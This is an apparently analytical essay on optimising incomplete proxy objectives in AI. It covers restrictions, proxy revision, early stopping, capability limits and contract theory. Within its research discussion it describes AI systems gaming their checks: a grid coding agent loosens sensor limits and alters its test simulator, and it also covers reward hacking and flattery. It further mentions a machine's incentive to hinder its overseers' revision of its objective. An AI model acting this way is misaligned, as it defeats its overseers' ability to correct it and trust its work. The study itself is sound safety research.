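Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. On the platform with squares, suppose no attribute can go below zero. A state with no well-being can still be worth 17.3, so Actual Balance fails for the platform that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) with a value of 16. That platform still loses, because the machine removes diversity as well. A loss also follows if every state with all the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the present one.

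These conditions are easier to apply to a real case than compactness, since they depend on a judgement that people can make. The designers have to decide whether they prefer the current platform to every possible platform on which the community's well-being is as low as it can go. They might well accept such a platform if the lowest level is mild boredom, but presumably not if it is widespread misery. But the user has to know what the lowest level is, and people rarely think about this for things they have taken for granted.

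Without diminishing returns, there may be no point at which giving up one value for more of another becomes a bad trade. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, a robot is unsure which of two rewards is the right one, and time spent collecting one can't be spent on the other. The best policy under constant returns is to collect only the likelier reward, but with even slightly diminishing returns it is to keep going back to both. The essay argues that people fear one-sided optimisation because they know that their own values have diminishing returns. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun would not be as good as one with both.

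A designer could build diminishing returns into a proxy, but this would help only the attributes it includes. A machine optimising a proxy with diminishing returns to both revenue and quality would balance the two, but would still reduce well-being, which the proxy omits, to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also put no limit on how far the machine optimises. If beauty had no floor in Neth's example, happiness could still never exceed 4.32. The machine would keep reducing beauty forever to raise happiness from 4.25 towards 4.32, so the true value would fall without limit for a gain of less than 0.08. A machine that ignored such tiny gains would do limited harm. Neth notes that the theorems are about the long run, and that predicting how soon the trouble starts would require assumptions about the machine's path.

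One of the NeurIPS reviewers rejected the whole set-up on similar grounds, because the model seems to need a machine that can do almost anything, whereas in 2020 engineers built AI systems for narrow tasks and tested each objective before relying on it. This objection is somewhat weaker now that general-purpose systems are common. It still applies to systems that can affect only a few things. For example, a platform's recommender cannot reduce an attribute that its choices don't influence.

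*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more precise result about limits on capability, using a different model. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The result is worse than if the agent had ignored the proxy and kept things as they are. But for any amount of information, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a user who limits the machine still has to choose the proxy well.

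## When is an incomplete objective safe to optimise, and for how long?

An incomplete objective is safe to optimise for as long as the machine takes resources from things that matter less, at the margin, than the things the objective includes. Depending on the initial state of the world, that period can be long or may not exist at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a user who restricts what the machine may change, revises the proxy as the world changes, or does both can do better than one who gives the machine a fixed proxy and never intervenes. Their proofs keep the compactness condition of Theorem 2 and also assume that the true value U is concave, so marginal returns never increase, and that the resource use C is convex, so each further unit of an attribute takes at least as many resources as the last.

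### Holding the omitted attributes still

Suppose the machine must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. The user gives it the true value with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels,

Ũ(named attributes) = U(named attributes, omitted attributes at their starting levels).

The proxy equals the true value in every state the machine can now reach, so increasing one increases the other. This is Proposition 2, which is nearly true by definition.

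The platform example, whose proxy consists of revenue and quality, shows what the restriction achieves. Each starting point lists revenue, quality, diversity and well-being in that order, and the highest possible value is 20.

| Start | Value at the start | End, no restriction | End, diversity and well-being held still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 14.1 | 16 |

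The first platform was wasting resources, and the machine uses them to increase revenue and quality without changing anything else. The second platform already uses all its resources, so the machine can do nothing. The restriction prevents a loss of 1.9 on the second platform, but it also rules out a gain of 4 that the platform could have had by giving up some diversity and well-being.

To use this remedy, the user must give the machine a list of the omitted attributes to hold still. This is somewhat easier than writing a complete objective, because the user doesn't have to know what each omitted attribute is worth. But the machine must be able to detect changes in these attributes, and well-being on the platform is extremely hard to measure. If the list misses one attribute that can fall without limit, Theorem 2 applies to it and the loss is unlimited again.

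Some researchers have tried to avoid the list by penalising change in general. In 2017, for instance, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a large penalty for making the world differ from how it would have been without the machine. This would also penalise changes the user wants, like the doubling of revenue in the first row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly.

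### Letting the user revise the proxy

In the interactive version of the model, the user checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off.

Being able to check on the machine and switch it off is not enough by itself. The model allows a machine to raise revenue by a tiny amount ε while lowering well-being by 1/ε, because the proxy still goes up. However soon the first check comes, some machine of this kind will have done more harm than good by then. The best result the user can guarantee is therefore a gain of zero, by switching the machine off immediately (Proposition 3).

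Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine is *efficient*, which rules out pointless destruction. An efficient machine never moves to a state if it could score at least as well on the proxy by moving to another that changes at least one attribute less and none more. It can still cut well-being, but only to increase revenue or quality. The assumption also excludes accidents, so the result that follows covers resources the machine diverts but not things it breaks by mistake.

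The user should then build the proxy from the most sensitive attributes, those where one more unit of the resource adds the most true value. If these attributes are strictly more sensitive than all the others, any efficient gain in the proxy raises the true value within some region around the current state (Theorem 3). This is because each unit of resource moves from a less sensitive attribute to a more sensitive one. The gain in true value is proportional to the distance moved, while the error from sensitivities changing along the way grows with the square of that distance, so the gain exceeds the error for small enough moves.

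On the platform, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). When revenue and quality are at level 1 and the other two attributes are at level 7, revenue and quality have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the others about 0.07, so revenue and quality are the right attributes to include in the objective. The value rises from 16 to 20 as all four attributes reach level 5, where their sensitivities are equal. If the user does not switch the machine off at that point, the value will fall to 14.1.

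A platform at (7, 7, 1, 1) needs the opposite proxy, diversity and well-being. The model limits how many attributes a proxy can include but not which ones, whereas real designers leave out well-being because they can't measure it. This is a serious gap, because people often neglect things for the same reason.

The machine must also move slowly enough to stay inside the safe region until the next check, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require its top speed times the interval between checks to be smaller than the region's radius. In the earlier example with two attributes, where the true value is s₁ + s₂ and the proxy is s₁, we can calculate how far the machine can raise s₁ before it loses all the true value it gained.

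| s₁ at the last check | s₂ at the last check | Rise in s₁ that cancels the whole gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 1.04 | 3.04 |
| −0.66 | 0.5 | 1.16 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A machine that raises s₁ by 1 between checks helps the user in the first two rows and harms them in the third. The closer the world is to its best state, the more often the user has to check. In the model, a user who checks too late can undo the damage by naming s₂ next. A real platform may not be able to win back people who have left, so the speed limit probably matters more in practice.

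Improvement can also stop well short of the best state. Suppose the platform is at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), which is worth 12.85, and the proxy can include only two attributes. Three attributes tie as the most sensitive, and whichever two of them the user picks, the machine may take resources from the third and leave well-being unchanged, which slightly lowers the true value.

### Trading the most sensitive attribute against the least

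Combining the two remedies solves this problem. The user names only the most and least sensitive attributes, the machine holds the others fixed, and the user chooses a new pair at the next check. This process converges to the best state (Proposition 5). From (1, 1, 1, 9.85), it takes three steps.

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
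| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.85 |
| Revenue and well-being | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Quality and revenue | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A proxy with two attributes is enough if the user keeps changing the proxy, however many things the user values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the method needs the assumptions of both remedies. The speed limit seems unnecessary here, because the proxy equals the true value while the other attributes stay fixed, but the other assumptions are still needed.

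| | Hold omitted attributes still | Revise the proxy | Combine the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user must know | What to hold still; how the named attributes trade off | Which attributes are most sensitive now | Which attribute is most sensitive now and which is least |
| Someone must observe | Changes in the omitted attributes | The whole current state | The whole current state |
| The user must control | What the machine may change | The proxy and the off switch | All of these |
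| Speed | No limit | Slow enough for the checks | Probably no limit |

Ranking sensitivities is easier than writing down the true value, because the user only has to judge where a little more of the resource would currently do more good. But the user cannot rank an attribute they have forgotten. The user must also remain able to change the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the machine must not hinder this. A capable machine that maximises revenue has a reason to hinder it, since a new proxy would lead to less revenue.

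### Stopping early

A user who cannot revise the proxy may still be able to stop optimising it before the true objective suffers. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take by receiving rewards, and its *policy* is how it chooses actions. The *occupancy measure* η of a policy lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The expected reward is then η·R, where R lists the reward for each action in each state.

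The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex shape with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. The angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing the parts that no policy can affect, measures how much they differ. It is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Baker's cosine compares directions in a similar way, but his workers can increase their effort in the same direction indefinitely, whereas here optimisation must change direction when it reaches a face.

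Training first moves the policy straight in the direction of the proxy reward. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the feasible region, it continues along that face, and each further face turns it further from the proxy's direction. The true reward falls once the path is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction.

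Suppose the user doesn't know the true reward but knows that it is within an angle θ of the proxy. As long as the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, the true reward cannot fall. This gives the stopping rule: stop before the first step on which

(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved by η) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward after the same removal. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.) The user therefore watches how quickly the proxy is still improving. With θ = 30°, training should stop when each unit of movement brings less than half the greatest possible gain.

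For example, suppose the path has four stretches of length 1, the reward vectors have length 1, and the true reward is exactly 30 degrees from the proxy. The true reward may lean towards the path or away from it.

| Angle between path and proxy | Proxy gain | True gain if the true reward leans away | True gain if it leans towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
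| 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 80° | 0.17 | −0.34 | 0.64 |

The rule stops before the last stretch, which avoids a loss of 0.34 in one case and forgoes a gain of 0.64 in the other. The user can't tell which case applies, and the rule always guards against the worse one.

The same geometry applies to the platform, because its true value is a simple sum of its four attributes. Revenue plus quality makes a 45-degree angle with that sum. The table shows where the rule stops a machine that starts from (1, 1, 7, 7), depending on the angle the designers assume.

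| Assumed angle θ | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (no early stopping) | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 10° | 6.96 | 1.23 | 16.4 |
| 30° | 6.12 | 3.54 | 19.3 |
| 45° | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 60° | 3.54 | 6.12 | 19.3 |

With the right angle, the machine stops at the best possible state, although its objective leaves out diversity and well-being. The example is favourable because the true value happens to lean directly away from the path. It also shows that a rough guess at the angle can be good enough.

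Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with a goal in one corner. They generated both rewards, so they knew the angle between them. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it reduced the true reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The typical run lost almost nothing in randomly generated environments, but more than 40 per cent in a grid with a cliff along one edge. About four fifths of the runs had no fall to prevent, so the rule often reduced the true reward for no benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

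If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping. The paper suggests estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which is possible when experts can recognise good behaviour but doesn't help with anything they also overlook. Calculating occupancy measures takes a lot of computation for large systems, and approximating them from trial runs adds noise.

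*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a related proposal, which is to stop updating a system's desires at some point in training. This could keep the desires from fitting the reward so closely that the system exploits the reward's flaws. As the title implies, stopping too soon is also risky.

### Why a nearly correct proxy can still need a limit

Even a very accurate proxy can be unsafe to optimise without limit. Cross and colleagues prove this for a bounded, continuous set of states. Suppose a proxy passes a test if it differs from the true value by more than α on less than a fraction β of states. However small α and β are, some proxy passes the test and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. One such proxy matches the true value except for a very thin spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues expect, though, that the most natural proxies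 to pass a strict test would be well aligned.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a more natural example. A machine can reach a terminal goal, which the user values for its own sake, or stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards it. The proxy's only error is that it gives a small reward for each step at the instrumental goal, one twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. After each visit to the terminal goal, the machine has to spend a very long time elsewhere. If it can get there only once in 1,000 steps, it averages a thousandth of the terminal reward per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns fifty times as much, so the machine stays there and never reaches the terminal goal. This mistake is easy to make because people often reward progress.

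### How much information would a safe fixed objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy calculate how much a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed objective safe without limiting the machine. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the machine brought them about.

Their definition of catastrophe relies on two baselines. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best average result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average result of a machine that knows its environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to what anyone wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised the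 output of a random network might rearrange the whole world to do so. The primordial value is therefore much lower than V₀. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between the two.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, which risks a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks once they were known, but the theorem concerns all possible tricks, and there are too many to list beforehand.

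Write q for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p for the highest *attainability* of any outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. To do at least as well as V†, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the designer's preferences. The expression in square brackets grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible. The proxy has to work as a contingency plan with about 1/p safe outcomes, so that the machine can move on to the next when one is out of reach.

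The theorem assumes that:

- the designer fixes the proxy before the machine learns about its environment
- the machine then maximises the proxy exactly, with full knowledge of that environment
- how good an outcome is has nothing to do with whether it is attainable
- the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other.

With V† at 0.5, the formula gives these minimum amounts of information:

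| q | Highest attainability p | Minimum information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 5 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a billion | 1.7 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a billion | 210 gigabytes |

So the requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare and each one is very unlikely to be attainable. Marklund and his co-authors think both are true of the coding agent. In that example, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

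The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because people who know that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one is bad too. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes of equal value and using the attainability of a group instead of a single outcome. The paper argues that this changes little because similar outcomes are about equally attainable, but that depends on how the outcomes are grouped. The group "the grid stays on and nobody tampers with the sensors" covers a huge number of records, and a capable agent could bring about one of them in almost any environment. For this group, p is close to 1 and the requirement nearly disappears. A designer would still have to convey the group's boundary, including what counts as tampering.

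The theorem also doesn't cover a proxy that changes after the machine starts work. The paper lists continual learning of preferences as a possible solution, but leaves open when it would be enough. The theorem also doesn't directly cover AI systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further updates, because these systems don't explicitly maximise an objective when in use.

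### Limiting capability by the right amount

The paper's other theorem, Goldilocks' law, concerns machines that optimise less hard. Such a machine picks its policy at random. It starts with a probability distribution over the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing, multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × proxy score), and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The *optimisation pressure* λ is zero for a machine that ignores the proxy and infinite for one that maximises it.

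The proof uses a proxy made up of a scaled-down copy of the true value plus random noise. A small increase in optimisation pressure from λ = 0 shifts probability towards better policies on average, provided that some of the starting policies are better than others. The true value therefore rises at first, however much the proxy scales it down.

To see why the amount of optimisation pressure matters, suppose a machine starts with 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 500 are useless and score 0 on both the proxy and the true value, 499 are good and score 1 on both, and one exploits a loophole, scoring 2 on the proxy but −1 on the true value.

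| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the loophole | Average proxy score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 45% | 1.45 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 86% | 1.86 | −0.71 |

The best pressure in this example is about 3. The theorem doesn't give a way to find it, and the proxy score can't be used to find it because that score keeps rising. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a large gain. If the proxy reflects the true value only very weakly, the improvement at the best pressure could be tiny.

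Cross and colleagues favour another kind of limit, the *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions. With the 1,000 policies above, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent chooses the loophole 1 time in 100, and its average true value is 0.98. That average is higher than at any pressure in the table, but only because loopholes are rare and good policies are common. If 100 of the 1,000 policies exploited the loophole, the top 10 per cent would contain only those policies.

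## How far does the theory of paying workers apply to training AI models?

The theory's account of the problem applies to AI training better than its remedies do. A model trained on only part of what its user values tends to neglect the rest, for much the same reason that a teacher paid by test scores neglects what the tests don't measure. But most remedies for distorted pay assume a worker who dislikes effort and risk and can resign, which may not be true of a trained model.

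### From contracts to reward functions

In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's reward to an *incomplete contract*, one that doesn't state what should happen in every situation. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract would have to specify the right action and reward for every possible input and output, which no designer can do. Contracts between people have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. A decorator whose contract doesn't mention the windows knows not to paint over them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way.

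*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2019 work as mostly a conceptual framework. That seems fair, since the comparison alone doesn't tell a developer how strong a reward should be. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) makes the stronger claim that the two problems have the same formal structure, though it allows that their solutions may differ. If the structure is the same, results about workers should hold for machines once the terms are translated. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) translates the multitask model in this way.

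### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang begin with four assumptions, which they call axioms:

- The quality of the machine's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
- The evaluation system covers only K of the N dimensions.
- The machine's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The machine has a fixed total of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.

The true value is w₁g₁(e₁) + … + w_Ng_N(e_N). Here eᵢ is the effort that goes into dimension i, gᵢ(eᵢ) is the quality it produces, and wᵢ, which is always positive, is how much the user values that quality. Quality is zero without effort and rises at a diminishing rate. The machine behaves as if it maximised the same sum with different weights:

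- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on an evaluated dimension, where rᵢ is its weight in the reward
- (1 − λ)wᵢ on an unevaluated one.

Training has partly instilled the user's objective in the machine. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than that objective, drives the machine's behaviour.

The proof starts from the machine's weights, which are exactly 1 − λ times the true weights on unevaluated dimensions and more than that on evaluated ones. The machine spreads its effort so that one more unit brings the same weighted return on every dimension. If an unevaluated dimension got at least as much effort as in the best allocation, its weighted return would be at most 1 − λ times the return in the best allocation, and so would every other dimension's. An evaluated dimension's weight has shrunk less, so its return could be that low only if it got more effort than in the best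 allocation. The other unevaluated dimensions would get at least their best amounts too. The total would then exceed the budget, so every unevaluated dimension must get less effort than in the best allocation.

For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valued but the machine's developer evaluates only one, with r = 1. Effort e produces quality √e, and the budget is 1.

| λ | Effort on the evaluated dimension | Effort on the other | True value |
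| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as structurally inevitable, but the loss it causes can be small. At λ = 0.25, the value is about 1 per cent below the best outcome. The value never falls below 1, while a machine that did nothing would produce 0, so in this model reward hacking never makes the outcome worse than doing nothing.

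In the models where omitted attributes fall to their floors, the starting state has value that can be lost. The same is true here if the budget is the working time of a hospital's nurses, who already divide it equally between two duties, for a value of 1.41. If a machine with λ = 0.9 takes over the timetable, it moves nearly all their time to the evaluated duty, and the value falls to 1.09. The machine does harm because it takes over resources that were in good use instead of adding new ones.

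The proof also requires the best allocation to put some effort into every dimension. Suppose quality is ln(1 + e) and the user values the evaluated dimension ten times as much as the other. The best allocation then puts the whole budget into the evaluated dimension, and so does the machine, so the user loses nothing.

Since every dimension has a positive true value, the model leaves out activities that are worthless to the user, like the teacher's coaching in test-taking tricks. This excludes much of what people call reward hacking. Wang and Huang give padded answers as an example of too much effort on one dimension, but if the user prefers short answers, the user doesn't value length at all. Their other example, flattery, fits better, because most people value a pleasant answer up to a point.

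The most important difference from the models of workers is that total effort is fixed. A bonus makes a worker work harder, so some bonus is usually worth paying even when the measure is distorted. With total effort fixed, the evaluation can only pull effort in the wrong direction, so the best λ is always zero. We can't use this result to decide how strongly to train a model, because models also learn to do the task from reward.

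### Predicting which dimensions suffer

A developer can calculate how an automated reward model responds to each dimension of quality, whereas an employer can rarely say exactly how a performance measure responds to each kind of effort. Wang and Huang use this calculation to define a distortion index, Dᵢ, which is the reward model's weight on dimension i divided by the true weight. They claim that a dimension with a higher index gets more effort if effort is equally productive in every dimension.

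This is true only if the user values all the dimensions equally. Suppose accuracy is worth 4 and a friendly tone is worth 1, the developer evaluates only tone, r = 1, λ = 0.5, and quality again equals √e. The index is 1 for tone and 0.5 for accuracy, but the machine puts 0.8 of its effort into accuracy and 0.2 into tone. The best split is 0.94 and 0.06, so tone gets 3.4 times the best amount and accuracy gets 0.85 times. In this example, the index does rank the dimensions by effort relative to the best amount.

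With a fixed budget, only a comparison between dimensions shows whether one gets too much effort. Wang and Huang's reading of an index above 1 on an evaluated dimension as a sign of too much effort, and one below 1 as a sign of too little, therefore doesn't hold either. If the reward weight in the two-dimension example is 0.8 instead of 1, then at λ = 0.5 the evaluated dimension has an index of 0.9 but still gets 0.76 of the effort, although the best share is 0.5.

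A developer could still use the index to decide what to monitor, but it would cover only the dimensions the developer had thought to list. The developer would also have to estimate λ. Wang and Huang suggest comparing the machine's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a model may keep the habits it learned from its reward even when nobody is scoring its work. The two behaviours would then look alike, and the estimate would be close to zero however distorted the model was.

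### Do more tools make the problem worse?

A fifth assumption is that each tool a machine uses, such as a web browser or a database, adds a dimension of quality (whether the machine uses it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero as T grows.

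That much follows from the assumptions. Wang and Huang then conclude that distortion grows without bound because it rises as coverage falls, but they haven't proved this. The table assumes that every pair interacts, the developer can evaluate five dimensions per tool, and all dimensions have equal true value, with r = 1 and quality equal to √e as before.

| Tools | Dimensions | Evaluated | Coverage | Loss of value at λ = 0.5 | Loss of value at λ = 0.9 |
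| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 465 | 150 | 32% | 5.7% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% | 3.5% | 42.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 22.7% |

The loss rises and then falls as the developer evaluates more dimensions. When the developer evaluates only a few of very many, diminishing returns limit how much effort the machine puts into those few. It spreads the rest of its effort over the unevaluated dimensions in the right proportions, because (1 − λ)wᵢ ranks them correctly. The conclusion would hold for a machine with λ = 1, which has absorbed none of the user's objective, but the model excludes that case. For most machines, the loss is probably most worrying in the middle range, where the developer evaluates enough dimensions to draw most of the effort away from the rest.

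A single overall score that weighted every dimension correctly would have a congruity of 1 and cause no distortion. Wang and Huang argue that a single score can't cover everything because it is only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1. This confuses how many numbers the evaluator reports with what affects those numbers. The practical difficulty is getting the weights right.

Their advice to improve coverage and lower λ together rests on a similar mistake. They argue that the two are complements because a lower λ helps more where coverage is poor, but that makes them substitutes, since better coverage reduces the benefit of a lower λ. In the table, cutting λ from 0.9 to 0.5 saves 26 percentage points at 32 per cent coverage but less than 3 at 91 per cent. A developer may still want to do both.

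Wang and Huang suggest testing their claim directly by giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unevaluated aspects of its work get worse. They also conjecture, but say they haven't proved, that above some level of capability a machine would start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, so a more capable machine could leave its user worse off.

### How a machine differs from an employee

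When a model works longer on a problem, its developer or user pays for the extra computing power, so the model bears no burden comparable to a worker's effort.

A company that sells access to a model does bear a private cost. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a seller who chooses which model to run and how many tokens (pieces of text) to spend on a task. The seller pays for each token and receives a share of the value of an accurate result, while the customer sees only the result. Suppose x thousand tokens give an accuracy of 20√x per cent, up to 100, and each thousand costs the seller as much as two percentage points of accuracy are worth. The seller and customer together would do best with 25 thousand tokens, which give perfect accuracy. A seller who receives half the value uses only 6.25 thousand and reaches 50 per cent. A half share is still best for the customer, who would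 have to give the seller the entire value to get perfect accuracy.

This is the old one-task problem with a company as the agent. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) likewise treats model providers as the agents, and finds that an affordable inspection that reveals which model the provider used removes the incentive problem. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) accepts that describing AI agents as maximisers of money partly conflates them with their providers. Contract theory fits these cases well, but they don't show that paying a model would change its behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, so one has to measure the response rather than assume it.

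AI models also differ from workers in risk aversion. A model trained to maximise its average reward needs no compensation for uncertainty, so distortion is the main remaining reason to weaken its reward. Tossing a coin to decide which task counts would not make the model balance its effort, because it would act as if each task always counted for half.

A model also can't resign, so its developer doesn't have to keep it willing to work, though the developer does pay for the computing power that a bad measure wastes. Models can decline requests, but they usually do so because of their training, and a developer who dislikes the refusals can retrain the model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes giving an assistant something closer to a career by making its memory, tenure and reputation depend on its conduct. The designer would then also decide how much weight the assistant gives to the future,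 which no employer can do for an employee.

A developer can change an AI model's motives, whereas an employer mostly has to choose among people who already have theirs. In Wang and Huang's terms, the developer can try to lower λ. This would be a better remedy than any available to a school district, but it requires the developer to convey the true objective to the model, which was the original problem.

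Building preferences into a machine can also make its predictions less useful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans 2026) compares training a predictor to respect the user's preferences with training it only for accuracy and applying the preferences afterwards. Suppose missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor with accurate probabilities should then treat any patient whose risk is above 20 per cent, and if the two errors later become equally bad, the doctor can raise the threshold to 50 per cent. A predictor trained on the first set of preferences may no longer distinguish between patients at 30 and 60 per cent risk, and no threshold can then separate them. Gans proves that applying preferences afterwards is at least as good if building them in makes accuracy less valuable during training and if users can apply the right threshold.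 When applying it is too demanding for users, building the preferences in can be better. The core result concerns yes-or-no predictions, so it is only suggestive about systems that act by themselves.

The developer also controls how much computing power the AI uses. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026), a designer gives each copy of a model a reward and a budget of computing power. The reward determines the mix of qualities in the output, and the budget determines only its scale, like the measure and the piece rate in Baker's model. A larger budget therefore can't correct a bad mix, but the designer can give several copies different rewards and combine their answers. To compile a list of research papers, for example, the designer could have each copy search a different topic and then merge the lists. This resembles giving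 teachers separate duties, but it costs less because the copies are identical and don't have to be hired separately.

### Does an AI system have interests of its own?

An employee has preferences before any contract exists, but LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system has no inherent values, only the objective function that people give it. On this view, the conflict of interest comes from people's inability to write that function completely and correctly, so developers should work on the objective rather than on ways to motivate the system.

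LaCroix adds that a good objective isn't enough, because a user may be unable to tell what a system is doing, and different people want different things from it. In the 2022 paper, LaCroix had gone further, calling unequal information the real cause and arguing that a principal who could see everything could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly, whatever the agent wanted. This seems too strong for AI. A developer may recognise bad answers one at a time without being able to write a reward that rules them all out, just as a homeowner may see that a job is careless and still not know how to write carefulness into a contract.

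*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) applies the theory more directly and adds the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't say which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market to them. A human agent has a legal duty to interpret such an instruction reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask for clarification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to supply these implied terms.

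Kolt rejects the older legal view that an AI agent merely responds to its programming, because such systems can already deceive people and withhold information. But Kolt also thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt and LaCroix therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both think that the theory identifies the problem and that paying the agent won't solve it.

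The remaining disagreement is about what training produces. People write the reward but not the resulting behaviour, and LaCroix notes that a system can behave badly even when its objective is a good proxy. After training, such a system may resemble an employee with motives of its own, even though it had none before. Wang and Huang avoid the question by claiming only that the machine acts as if it had the weights in their model. That is enough for predicting neglect, but the question matters more when choosing a remedy, since rewriting the objective won't help much if it was already right.

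*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the principal still suffers losses with an artificial agent because instructions are incomplete and because the agent reads things the principal never sees. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved, and one that shops online may rely on a seller's page that its user would have distrusted. The principal's remaining options are to review the agent's actions and limit what it can do. Giving the agent more freedom reduces the need for review but lets more go wrong, and employers face the same trade-off with workers.

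### What market prices can correct

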